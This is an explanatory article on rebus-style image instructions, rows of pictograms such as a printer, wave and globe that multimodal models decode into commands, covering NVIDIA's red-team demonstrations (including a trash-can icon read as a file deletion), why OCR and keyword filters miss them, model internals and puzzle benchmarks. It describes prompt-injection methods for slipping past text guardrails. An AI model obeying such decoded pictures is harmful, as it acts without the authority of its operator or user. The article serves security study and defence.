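# Rebus-style image instructions: how multimodal models decode them, why text filters miss them, and what checks can catch them

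## What a rebus-style instruction is and where the concern came from

A rebus-style instruction is a row of pictures, with no written words, that a reader can turn into a command. *Securing Agentic AI*, a post on NVIDIA's developer blog, gives an example made up of a printer, a person waving and a globe. An AI model read the pictures as "print hello world" and wrote the matching program.

The printer stands for what a printer does, "print", the wave for what people say when they wave, "hello", and the globe for the planet, "world". Printing "hello, world" is also the traditional first exercise in programming courses, so a reader who has worked out "print" and "hello" hardly needs the globe.

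A rebus is a puzzle in which pictures, letters or their arrangement stand for words or sounds that together form a word or phrase. The rebuses that researchers use to test AI models often include letters. One worked example in *RebusBench*, the test set in *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (2026), is a red letter E followed by "GO GO", which gives "ready to go". *Puzzled by Puzzles* (2025) tells models to expect text, logical operators and letters to add or take away. A rebus-style instruction instead consists only of pictograms, simple pictures that each stand for an object, an action or an idea.

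Reading such a row requires a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and produces text or, if a developer has connected it to other software, tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a file or send a message. Developers want VLMs to solve picture puzzles. The security concern arises when the solution is an instruction and the model follows it, even though it didn't come from anyone with the authority to give it.

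### Prompt injection, filters and agents

Security people call this prompt injection, meaning content that makes a model follow instructions its operator (whoever deploys the model) or its user did not authorise. It works because the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the question concerns all reach the model through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of applications built on language models to this lack of separation between instructions and data. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which data typed into a form runs as a database command.

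A prompt injection is direct when the attacker addresses the model, and indirect when the instruction arrives in material the model was only meant to read. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the non-profit foundation's list of security risks, describes a scenario for each. In the direct scenario, an attacker tells a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines and query private data. In the indirect one, an ordinary user asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions.

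Prompt injection stayed first in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the danger were smaller than practitioners believe. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, says the new entry also covers instructions in images, audio and video.

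Most of the defences in front of a model were designed for text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts written characters from an image as text. A keyword filter blocks or flags text that contains listed words or patterns. Developers can run it on what the user types and on what OCR returns. A guard model is a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Some guard models take only text, while others also take images. Pictures of a printer, a wave and a globe contain no characters for OCR to extract, so a keyword filter that depends on OCR has nothing to match.

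How much a missed instruction matters depends on what the model can do. A chatbot without tools can at worst write something unwelcome, but an agent can take actions. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025), a presentation from the same NVIDIA team, defines an agent as an AI application that feeds its output back as input to further requests, or that uses delegated authority to take actions as the user. The second part matters more for picture instructions, because such an agent has the user's permissions.

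### The NVIDIA demonstrations

NVIDIA published the post on 31 July 2025, according to *AI Red Team*, the company's index of the team's articles. A red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses before someone else does. NVIDIA's author page for Daniel Teixeira, a senior offensive security researcher there, lists the post as one of his.

A change in how models handle images prompted the work. Earlier attacks on multimodal systems, which accept images or sound as well as text, often relied on the system using OCR to convert the attacker's words in an image into ordinary text. NVIDIA's team was responding to OpenAI's announcement of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. According to the team, these models turn each kind of input into vectors (lists of numbers) and process them all in a single network, without first converting them to text. The team makes the same point about Llama 4, a Meta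 model with an early-fusion design, in which image and text enter the main layers as one sequence. If a model can process an image without converting it to text, the image can carry an instruction without containing any text.

The part of this account that relies on OpenAI is poorly supported. NVIDIA cites OpenAI's announcement *Thinking with images* (16 April 2025), which describes models that crop, zoom and rotate a picture while they reason about it. OpenAI says they do this without separate specialised models, but the announcement doesn't mention concatenated vectors, a unified decoder or picture puzzles, all of which NVIDIA cites it for. This doesn't undermine the demonstrations, which depend on what the models did, but it leaves the explanation of why they worked as NVIDIA's own inference.

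The post first shows an older example, an image of a person in a T-shirt that includes the line of code print("Hello, World"). The model extracts the line and produces the program. It then produces the same kind of program from a picture of the printer, the wave and the globe, which contains no text.

In the other code example, a sleeping person, a dot and a stopwatch suggest "sleep timer", which NVIDIA interprets as a function that pauses a program for some length of time. NVIDIA does not explain the dot, but a programmer would probably read it as the dot that joins two names in code. In that case, the row is more like code written in pictures than a sentence.

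The remaining two examples concern file commands. A cat next to a document stands for "cat", the Unix command that displays a file's contents. This is a rebus in the oldest sense, since the animal and the command share only a name. A trash can next to a document stands for deleting a file, a meaning familiar from decades of desktop icons.

These examples differ in how many of three easily confused steps the model completes: decoding (working out what the pictures say), obeying (treating that as an instruction) and acting (carrying it out through a tool). For "hello world", NVIDIA reports that the model generated code, which is not the same as running it. The caption of the deletion video states that the model executes the command, but the body of the post says only that a model can interpret the same pictures as a file deletion command.

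### What the post leaves out

The evidence for this is a handful of videos, each with a caption and a few sentences of commentary. The written post includes no success rates or numbers of trials, so a recorded success is hard to interpret. If a picture row works on one attempt in twenty, someone who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a video of that success would look the same as a video of an attack that always works.

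The post also reports no controls. A simple one would be to show the model the same pictures in a different order, or three unrelated pictures with the same request, and see whether it still writes code. Another would be to run the T-shirt and the picture row the same number of times, to see whether the attack works less often without words. The post also doesn't describe any trial with an OCR scanner or a keyword filter screening the model's input. NVIDIA argues that such filters miss the pictures because of how they work, which is a good argument but an untested one in the post.

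The accompanying prompt matters more than any of this. A VLM usually receives text with an image, and the post does not give the text used in each demonstration. If the user wrote "work out this puzzle and write the code", the model did what the user asked, and the demonstration shows puzzle-solving. If the user wrote "describe this image" and the model wrote a program anyway, the image changed what the model was doing. If there was no text, the model had to infer what the sender wanted, and it was reasonable to treat the pictures as a request.

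A model can delete a file only if somebody has given it access to a terminal and to the file. The post also does not make clear what the model could access in each demonstration, whether it ran in a closed test environment, or whether it had to ask a person before acting. It does not match each demonstration to a named model either. That alone would make the demonstrations difficult to rerun, and o3 and o4-mini, the two models whose launch inspired the work, are no longer available in ChatGPT.

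None of this is unusual for a red-team post. NVIDIA describes the team's job as exposing weaknesses, and one working example is enough to show that an attack is possible. But it doesn't show how often the attack would work, and it gives little support to the post's broader claims, such as that guardrails based on OCR "are becoming ineffective".

### Words, pixel noise, emoji and pictograms

Writing on image-based attacks tends to group very different inputs together. Four of these inputs need separate names, because a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

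The most familiar kind of image instruction is written text, as on the T-shirt, and is usually called typographic injection. Cisco's security researchers say an agent may come across such text on web pages, in advertisements and popups, on insurance claims and receipts, and on physical signs in front of a camera. They also studied how font size, rotation, blur and contrast affect whether the injection succeeds. Even when the letters are faint or distorted, a good enough OCR program could in principle recover them. An OWASP conference programme (OWASP, 2026) includes a borderline case, in which the instruction becomes visible only after the application resizes the image. A scanner that checks the stored file is then checking a different picture from the one the model receives.

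A pictogram works on the model through the same meaning it has for a person, unlike attacks that use computed pixel patterns. In one kind of pixel attack, the attacker computes small changes to an image's pixel values that push the model towards a different output while the picture looks unchanged. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that act on what they see, distinguishes these noise-based attacks from injections that rely on visible structure and meaning. Computed patterns can also be visible. In January 2026 NVIDIA described adversarial patches, which an attacker can print and stick on an object, where anyone can see them, but the patterns have no meaning to a person.

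Emoji typed as text are characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists the waving hand as U+1F44B, and a keyword filter can search for that number as easily as for the word "delete". A screenshot of the same emoji is an image and doesn't contain that number. NVIDIA's *How Hackers Exploit AI’s Problem-Solving Instincts*, published a week after the first post, blurred this distinction when it summed up the earlier work as hiding instructions in "symbols, emojis, and visual puzzles". In practice, a row of emoji is text if someone can select it with a cursor and paste it into a text box as characters.

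A rebus-style instruction is made of pictograms that exist only as pixels. They contain no letters for OCR to read and no character codes for a text filter to check. They also need no computed noise, so a detector built to find such noise would not be expected to flag them. In practice, some instructions will mix pictograms with text. Many document icons have a file type such as "TXT" printed on them, so a row that includes one does contain written characters, though not ones that reveal the command.

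### Who supplies the picture

A picture can reach the model in two ways, and the same row of pictograms means something different in each.

In the first situation, the user supplies the image. A person uploads the pictures of the printer, the wave and the globe to a chat window or gives them to a coding assistant. If that person wants a "hello world" program, this is harmless. It becomes a security problem when the operator has forbidden the request and the user chose pictures to get it past a text filter, or when the user got the pictures from somebody else and does not know what they mean. NVIDIA's demonstrations look closer to this situation than to the second. One caption calls the cat and the document a "visual prompt", and the post does not describe an agent finding any of the images in a web page or document.

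In the second situation, a third party plants the image in a page or document that an agent reads on a user's behalf. The user may have asked for a summary or a price comparison and has never seen the image. NIST defines indirect injection by the attacker's ability to modify outside material. Pictures easily meet this condition because people without access to a company's systems can still post an image on a public site or send in an invoice. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports a vendor's disclosure of such an image planted in a public code repository, but its instructions were written words.

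A row of pictograms planted in a page faces more obstacles than one uploaded by a user. The agent has to receive the image, and some agents take only the page's text. The model then has to decode the pictures unprompted while working on another task, and treat the result as an order addressed to it rather than as decoration. A user who uploads a puzzle usually removes most of these obstacles by asking about it.

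## How a model turns a row of pictures into a sentence

A language model works on sequences of vectors, so a VLM must first turn an image into vectors. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that researchers still use as a test bed, is a convenient example because its design is public. It consists of an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model called Vicuna.

### From pixels to tokens

The encoder takes a square image, 336 pixels on each side, and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 24 patches along each side, or 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Suppose the printer, the waving person and the globe stand side by side, each filling a third of the image's width. Each is then 112 pixels wide, or 8 patches, and if it is as tall as it is wide, it covers 64 patches. A single patch might contain only a corner of the printer's paper tray.

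Making the image square can change the message. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes LLaVA as cropping the image to a square before resizing it. If the row is three times as wide as it is high, a crop from the middle would keep the waving person and lose the printer and the globe. Padding the row with blank space instead keeps all three but makes each one smaller. Two applications built on the same model could therefore give it different pictures from the same file.

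The encoder turns each patch into a vector. It is a transformer, a network in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from the others, so the final vector for the corner of the paper tray can reflect the rest of the printer. The connecting network, usually called a projector, then converts each patch vector into one of the same size as the vectors the language model uses for text. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give the general recipe, which for LLaVA-1.5 comes to:

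pᵢ = proj(vᵢ), for i = 1 to 576

x = [p₁, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, e_T]

Here vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, and pᵢ is its projection, often called a visual token. The vectors e₁ to e_T represent the prompt's T text tokens (words or pieces of words), and x is the single sequence that the language model processes.

The patches enter this sequence row by row. The model gets eight patches from the top of the printer, eight from the top of the waving person and eight from the top of the globe, then the next strip of each. To read the pictures from left to right, it has to reassemble each object from these interleaved strips.

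The model combines information from different positions in the sequence through attention. For each position i, it computes a weight for every position j that i can draw on, proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d). The vector qᵢ encodes what kind of information is relevant to position i, kⱼ encodes what kind position j holds, and d is the length of these vectors. The model then updates position i with a weighted average of information from those positions. If the user's question follows the image, each token of the question can draw on all 576 visual tokens, and so can each word of the answer as the model generates it. This process doesn't produce a transcript of the image that a text filter could inspect.

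Other VLMs compress the image first. MiniGPT-4 uses a module called a Q-Former to reduce the encoder's output to a small set of tokens, and Qwen-VL-Chat uses a layer with 256 learned queries, so every image becomes 256 tokens, according to *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026). By contrast, LLaVA-NeXT, in the set-up described in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), encodes up to five views of an image separately, which gives as many as 2,880 tokens. Extra tokens help most with fine detail. Pictograms are large, simple shapes, so they probably need fewer tokens than small print does.

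### The training that ties pictures to captions

LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to match each image in a batch with its caption. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so only 32,768 of about 1.07 billion possible pairings were correct.

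The training objective compares every image with every caption. *DiffCLIP* (2025) sets it out for vectors of length 1, and with slightly different letters it reads:

Sᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · bⱼ) / τ

L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ) ]

L_text = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼᵢ) ]

L = (L_image + L_text) / 2

The vector aᵢ represents image i and bⱼ represents caption j. Both have length 1, so their dot product aᵢ · bⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing it by the temperature τ gives the score Sᵢⱼ, and Sᵢᵢ is the score of a true pair. The fraction in L_image is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i out of all N captions. The negative logarithm of this probability is a penalty, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as it falls. L_text is the same penalty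 for finding the right image for a caption. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce L, the average of L_image and L_text.

A low temperature, τ, turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. In a batch of three, for example, a picture of a printer might have a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to each of the other two. The right caption then gets a probability of about 68% at τ = 0.07, the value with which Radford and colleagues began training, and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.01, the lowest value they allowed.

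This objective rewards a match with the whole caption, and captions contain much more than the names of objects. A photo of a printer may come with the words "laser printer" or with advice on how to print on both sides of the page. Training moves the picture's vector towards either kind of caption, so the encoder can learn to link the picture to printing as well as to printers. Radford and colleagues collected their data by searching for 500,000 queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. "Print", "hello" and "world" would all easily meet that threshold, though it is harder to guess what sort of pictures the search for "hello" returned.

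Vicuna was trained only on text, so it still can't interpret CLIP's vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how LLaVA's developers solve this. They freeze the encoder and the language model, then train only the projector on captioned images until the language model can reproduce the captions from the visual tokens. A later stage also updates part of the language model.

Training an image encoder on captions helps but isn't necessary. Krojer and colleagues also attached language models to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. These models could still describe images, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10 from a GPT-4o-based judge, compared with 6.8 for models with caption-trained encoders.

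### Four routes from a picture to a word

In the simplest case, a picture stands for the thing it shows, so a picture of a printer means "printer". Many rebuses need a different word, which the reader has to work out by association, shared sound or convention.

Association links an object to what it does, where it belongs or what goes with it, so a printer can suggest "print" or "office". *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested links between objects and places. The researchers cut single objects out of photographs, replaced everything else with grey, and asked two VLMs which of eight scenes each object came from. LLaVA-1.5 chose the right scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL3.5 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When the researchers accepted any scene in which the object appeared in their data, the figures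 rose to about 85%, though this also made lucky guesses more likely.

The models often chose the right scene even when they couldn't identify the object. LLaVA chose the right scene in 41.8% of the trials where it chose the wrong name for the object. So a model can connect a picture to an associated idea without first settling on the object's name. The prompt asked for the scene, though, so the experiment doesn't show that models make these associations unprompted.

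Other pictures stand for a word that sounds like the name of the thing shown, as when a picture of an eye stands for "I". The model has to get from the picture to the word "eye", and then from "eye" to "I". The second step depends on pronunciation, which a model trained on written text learns about only indirectly, from rhymes, puns and dictionaries. NVIDIA's picture of a cat for the "cat" command is easier to decode because the two words are also spelled the same.

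Convention covers meanings that people have agreed on, such as a raised hand for "hello" or a trash can for "delete". In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that models did better on emoji puzzles when they could swap each emoji for a word than when the answer relied on a social convention that the icon doesn't show. With Chinese idioms, which can combine sound, convention and depiction, models often recovered some of the characters but not the idiom.

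Rebuses with letters can convey words in more ways. *Reasoning Riddles* (2025) has a category for puzzles in which position matters, such as "GET" written above "IT" for "get over it". A plain row of pictograms uses position mostly to order the words.

A solver also has to realise that the literal reading is wrong. The prompt in *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* includes an explanation of what a rebus is, at least one solved example and an instruction not to read the image literally. A model that encounters a row of icons on a web page gets none of this help.

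### Working out "print hello world"

Each of the three pictures in NVIDIA's example has several plausible readings. Here are four for each, chosen for illustration.

| Picture | What it shows | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Printer | printer | print, paper, office |
| Waving person | person | wave, hello, goodbye |
| Globe | globe | world, travel, internet |

With one word per picture and the order fixed, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, or 384 if the words can come in any order. Most are gibberish, such as "paper person internet", but several make sense, such as the instruction "print goodbye world".

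The order of the pictures rules out some readings. English runs from left to right and puts the verb first in a command, so a printer at the start of a row suggests "print". How common a phrase is matters more. Suppose the literal words fit each picture better, with invented scores of 0.6 for "printer" against 0.2 for "print", 0.4 for "wave" against 0.3 for "hello", and 0.5 for "globe" against 0.3 for "world". Multiplying the scores gives 0.12 for "printer wave globe" and 0.018 for "print hello world", so the literal reading scores almost seven times higher. But if "print hello world" is a thousand times more common as a phrase, including that factor makes its score 150 times higher than the literal reading's.

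A VLM generates one token at a time rather than listing 64 candidates and multiplying. The effect is similar, because each token depends on both the visual tokens and the words before it. Once the model has written "print", "hello" becomes more likely, and after "print hello", "world" has few plausible alternatives.

Context can change which reading the model chooses. If the user has asked for code, "print" becomes even more likely because it is also a Python function. If the user has asked for a description, "a printer, a person waving and a globe" is a correct and complete answer, so the model doesn't need to interpret the pictures further. On a travel agency's website, "goodbye" and "travel" would be more likely than they are here.

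Li and colleagues found that when a symbol sequence gets harder, many models fall back on "the most statistically accessible phrase" instead of the one the symbols support. "Hello world" is one of the most familiar phrases in programming, so NVIDIA's example is close to the best case for a decoder. The language model can produce the phrase with little information from the pictures. It would not have this advantage with a row that stood for an unusual file name or a particular number.

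The same tendency could make the order of the pictures matter less than it should. A model shown the globe, the waving person and the printer, in that order, might still answer "print hello world". *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which VLMs were surprisingly robust to shuffled image patches.

### Testing and revising a reading

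An ordinary VLM commits to a reading as it writes. A reasoning model first produces a longer working text, in which it can test a reading and try another if the first doesn't fit. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked o3 to read a notebook in a photo. The model loaded the image, detected that the writing was upside down, rotated the image and cropped the lower part to examine it more closely.

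With the picture row, the same process might begin with "printer, person, globe", which isn't a sentence. If the model reads the printer as the verb "print", it still has to work out what to print. "Person globe" and "wave world" make little or no sense as answers, but "hello world" fits. One prompt in *Reasoning Riddles* asks models to work in roughly this way, first describing the image, then explaining how its elements relate to each other, and only then giving a solution.

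NVIDIA reports that the model's reasoning steps included the label "Deciphering image puzzles", and takes this as a sign that developers train current models to solve such puzzles. The label suggests that the model was by then treating the pictures as a puzzle rather than a scene to describe, but it can't show how the model was trained.

Revision doesn't always lead to the right answer. OpenAI warns that its models may follow different lines of visual reasoning on repeated attempts at the same problem, some of them wrong, and that a basic perception error can spoil the answer even when the model uses its image tools correctly. The written reasoning can also mislead a reader. Li and colleagues found models giving long, competent-looking derivations for mathematical diagrams they had misread. Similarly, a model could guess "hello world" from the globe and the wave, then write an orderly explanation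 of each picture to fit that guess. Whether or not the written reasoning is accurate, it is often the first place the hidden sentence appears in words.

### Shared representations inside the model

If a model connects pictures to words through its internal vectors, a picture and a word for the same thing should have similar representations somewhere in the model. Goh and colleagues reported an early sign of this in 2021, when they described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, individual units that respond to one concept across different forms of input.

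CLIP is trained to bring the representations of matching pictures and captions together, so some overlap is expected. Overlap is less obvious in a VLM whose language model learned from text alone. Krojer and colleagues tested this case by comparing each visual token with word representations from inside the same language model. The words came from about three million image captions, and each representation kept the context of its sentence. A token counted as interpretable if the nearest words described what was in or around its image patch. GPT-5 judged the matches, and its verdicts agreed substantially with human annotations. Across 15 VLMs, an average of 68% of visual tokens were interpretable by this method, compared with 32% and 24% by two older methods. In most of these models, the language model had stayed frozen and only the projector had been trained.

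Visual tokens entering the language model resemble words in context more than isolated words. They are most similar to the representations text has after several layers of processing, around layers 8 to 16, so the projector seems to produce something closer to a meaning than to a word.

Wybitul and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from words to pictures. They took the internal representation of a word such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3, a Google VLM, and altered a plain grey image until its representation in the same layer pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what it showed. Even when the images were made using the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about half of the activities.

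GPT-5 was given the category when these recognition rates were measured, and without that hint it reliably recognised only animals. Images for famous people, nationalities and a small set of language-model tasks failed almost completely. The model may not link these ideas to pictures, or the method may have failed to find the link. Some of the generated images contained written words instead of objects, which suggests that the model connects writing in images to ordinary text very early too.

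There is evidence that images and text don't simply share concepts inside these models. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's vectors down into recurring components that people can try to label. In every model tested, almost all the components responded only to images or only to text. The two kinds can still be connected if an image component and a text component regularly correspond, and the study includes a measure of such pairs. A "shared" concept would then be two linked components rather than a single one for both the printer and the word "print". *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) proposes a strict test, in which a truly shared concept should have the same average squared activation for images and text.

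The disagreement arises partly because some researchers study embedding spaces like CLIP's, while others study the layers of a language model that has received visual tokens. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on a VLM and identified multimodal concepts alongside purely visual and purely textual ones. Different kinds of association may also arise at different points in the network. Vilas and colleagues found that image tokens carried the identity of a scene throughout the network, while the simpler distinction between indoors and outdoors emerged only late or not at all.

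These findings make it plausible that a model could get from a picture of a waving person to "hello" without any text in the image. But the studies mostly cover single concepts in photographs or computer-generated images, and they don't examine how a model combines three pictograms into a command.

### Whether early fusion opens the route

NVIDIA attributes picture instructions to early fusion, using Llama 4 as its example. It describes early fusion in five steps: an encoder turns the image into patch vectors, a projector maps them into the language model's space, the software reserves places for them among the text tokens, the vectors fill those places, and the transformer processes the whole sequence.

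Almost all of this also describes LLaVA-1.5, which is not considered a new kind of architecture. Its visual and text tokens also enter the language model's first layer as one sequence. A model that differed in this respect would keep the image outside the text sequence and connect it to the language model through additional cross-attention modules. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes this as the other common way of joining images and text.

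Llama 4 differs mainly in its training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) says that early fusion allowed the company to pre-train the model jointly on large amounts of unlabelled text, images and video. In an adapter-based VLM such as LLaVA, developers add vision to a language model already trained on text. Meta's download page, *Llama 4 models*, contrasts the company's approach with "separate, frozen multimodal weights".

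Llama 4 differs less from LLaVA than that phrase implies. It still has a separate vision encoder, with much the same ancestry as LLaVA's. The encoder is based on MetaCLIP, Meta's counterpart to CLIP. Meta trained it separately, alongside a frozen Llama model, so that its output would suit the language model better.

The interpretability results weaken NVIDIA's claim further. Wybitul and colleagues found pictures and words aligned in the first layer of Gemma 3, an adapter-based model. Krojer and colleagues found interpretable visual tokens in systems where only a small projector had been trained to connect the two. So a model can represent a picture similarly to a word without early fusion, and a defender shouldn't assume that an adapter-based design protects a model from picture instructions.

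Early fusion could still make the route easier to use, because a model trained on pictures and text together from the start has had more chances to learn what people mean by a row of icons. Wybitul and colleagues expect richer links in early-fusion models such as Chameleon, but leave testing this to future work. A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same data, one jointly and one with an adapter, and compare how often each decodes the same picture rows. NVIDIA's demonstrations don't include this comparison, so they can't separate the effect of early fusion from that of a larger or better-trained language model.

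OpenAI's models are harder to classify, because the company has published little about their internal design. Its developer guide, *Images and vision*, explains how it resizes images and charges for them. OpenAI counts tiles of 512 by 512 pixels for o3 and patches of 32 by 32 for o4-mini, the two models that prompted NVIDIA's work. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels counts as 675 tokens with o3 at high detail and about 1,761 with o4-mini.

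The guide also describes patch counting for later models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* applies it to GPT-5.6. For that model, an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels comes to 35,344 patches at original detail. This exceeds the limit of 30,000, so the user has to choose a lower level of detail.

These figures are consistent with a model that processes an image as a sequence of pieces, as LLaVA does. But they are billing rules, so we can't tell from them whether o3 has a separate image encoder, at what point it combines image and text, or whether OpenAI trained it on both from the start. Finding out whether an OpenAI model can decode a row of pictograms requires testing it on one.

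## How reliably models solve picture puzzles

Researchers have run many tests with picture puzzles, though not with picture commands. They show a model a rebus, ask for the hidden word or phrase, and count the right answers. The best model solves more than half of the puzzles in some test sets and fewer than one in ten in another.

### From GPT-4V to o3

*REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) contains 333 original puzzles with answers in 13 categories, such as cities, films and composers. Almost 28% of the answers are towns in Massachusetts. In one puzzle, a forest and a bowl of gumbo without its final O stand for *Forrest Gump*. The prompt named the answer's category and told the model it could think for as long as necessary.

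GPT-4o solved 41.7% of the puzzles, up from 24.0% for its predecessor GPT-4V, while no open model reached 3%. GPT-4o's score fell from 52.4% on easy puzzles to 32.5% on medium ones and 7.1% (two of 28) on hard ones. Seven paid participants solved 82.0% of the puzzles they tried, including 53.6% of the hard ones. They could search the web and look up images, so the comparison with the models is somewhat unequal.

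The researchers also asked four models how confident they were in each answer, and all four were overconfident. GPT-4o had the best Brier score, 0.242. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that solved 41.7% of the puzzles and stated a confidence of 41.7% every time would score 0.243, so GPT-4o's estimates were hardly better than giving the same confidence for every puzzle.

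Newer models did better on a different set. *Puzzled by Puzzles* covers 432 English puzzles from the teaching website ESL Vault. OpenAI's o3 gave the exact answer to 54.6% of them, o4-mini to 48.2% and GPT-4o to 18.8%. Human non-experts scored 16.4% to 37.2%, and experts scored 76.4%. The launch of o3 and o4-mini prompted NVIDIA's demonstrations, so these figures roughly show what that generation of models could decode.

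The same study replaced each image with a detailed written caption to find out how much the models depended on seeing the puzzle. With captions, o4-mini's score fell by about 7 percentage points, to 41.1%, and GPT-4o's fell by less than 3. These models therefore seem to struggle mostly after they have recognised what is in the picture. A separate test of CLIP-style image encoders is consistent with this, since image resolutions above 256 pixels brought no consistent improvement.

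### Substitution, wordplay and negation

*Puzzled by Puzzles* also labels each puzzle with the skills it requires. A puzzle can have several labels. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for six of the eleven skills.

| Skill | Puzzles | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and arithmetic | 18 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 27.8 |
| Symbolic substitution | 35 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 28.6 |
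| Spatial position | 97 | 50.5 | 43.3 | 22.7 |
| Phonetics and wordplay | 78 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 16.7 |
| Visual metaphors and cultural references | 23 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 13.0 |
| Absence or negation | 12 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

Symbolic substitution puzzles, in which a symbol stands for a word or meaning, are the closest match to a row of pictograms. The best score on these was 65.7% (23 of 35), noticeably higher than the best score on wordplay, although with so few puzzles the gap could easily differ in a new sample. Most puzzles in the set also contain writing. Only 92 of the 432 lack the text-recognition label, and the study doesn't report a separate score for those.

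Emoji puzzles are closer to a row of pictures without words. Li and colleagues set emoji tasks at three levels. At the first, a model has to turn emoji into an English word. For example, a pine tree and an apple make "pineapple". The second level uses English idioms, and the third uses Chinese idioms of four or more characters.

| Task | Items | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 843 | F1 of 55.8 |
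| English idioms | 783 | F1 of 35.2 |
| Chinese four-character idioms | 1,360 | 3.3% accuracy |
| Longer Chinese idioms | 189 | 5.0% accuracy |

F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes). A partly right answer can earn credit, so an F1 of 55.8 doesn't mean GPT-4o solved 55.8% of the items. The drop from English to Chinese idioms reflects both a harder task and a stricter measure. The Chinese task is harder partly because some clues depend on sound, as when a picture of a bucket (*tǒng*) stands for the character for "same" (*tóng*).

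A model read a smiling face, a lightbulb and a prohibition sign as "bright idea" instead of "not the brightest bulb". If it ignored the sign in the same way in a row of images meant as "do not delete", it would reverse the instruction. *Puzzled by Puzzles* also found that models had difficulty with absence and negation, but the evidence is limited: one study used 12 puzzles, and the other published only one example.

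In the other error, a model given an idiom with eight symbols interpreted the opening correctly but then produced an idiom of only four characters. NVIDIA's rows contain two or three pictures, so a model has fewer chances to lose track of them.

### Open-weight models and puzzles made of words

The lowest scores come from RebusBench, the set of 1,164 puzzles in *Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight*. The paper tested nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and gave them one or three solved examples in the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored highest, with 8.08% exact matches when given three examples.

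Larger models scored only slightly higher. Given one example, InternVL 3.5 scored 4.73% with 4 billion parameters and 5.15% with 30 billion. RebusBench's developers conclude that current architectures lack the reasoning needed to connect pictures with idioms. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because they tested no proprietary models. One such model, o3, had already solved more than half of another puzzle set from ESL Vault, a site RebusBench also draws on.

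Many of the sample puzzles are also very different from a row of icons such as a printer, a wave and a globe. One is the word "CAKE" with a slice cut out of it, for "slice of cake". Another is "0, 2, 3" and the word "BLAME", for "no one to blame". To solve it, a model has to notice that the 1 is missing and then read "no 1" as "no one". A model that fails at such puzzles could still read a plain row of icons.

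### Better readings that models find and then drop

A final answer doesn't show which readings a model considered. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of eleven models on 400 puzzles, 300 Chinese and 100 English. Final-answer accuracy ranged from 14.2% for MiniMax M3 to 57.2% for Qwen 3.8 Max.

The researchers divided each piece of reasoning into steps. After each step they recorded the model's candidate answers, the evidence it had used and how well the two fitted together. They then gave this state of the reasoning a score:

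Q = (q_A + q_E + q_V) / 3

Here q_A is 1 if the preferred answer is right and 0 otherwise. The term q_E ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how much of the necessary evidence the model has found, and q_V is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the evidence supports the candidate answer.

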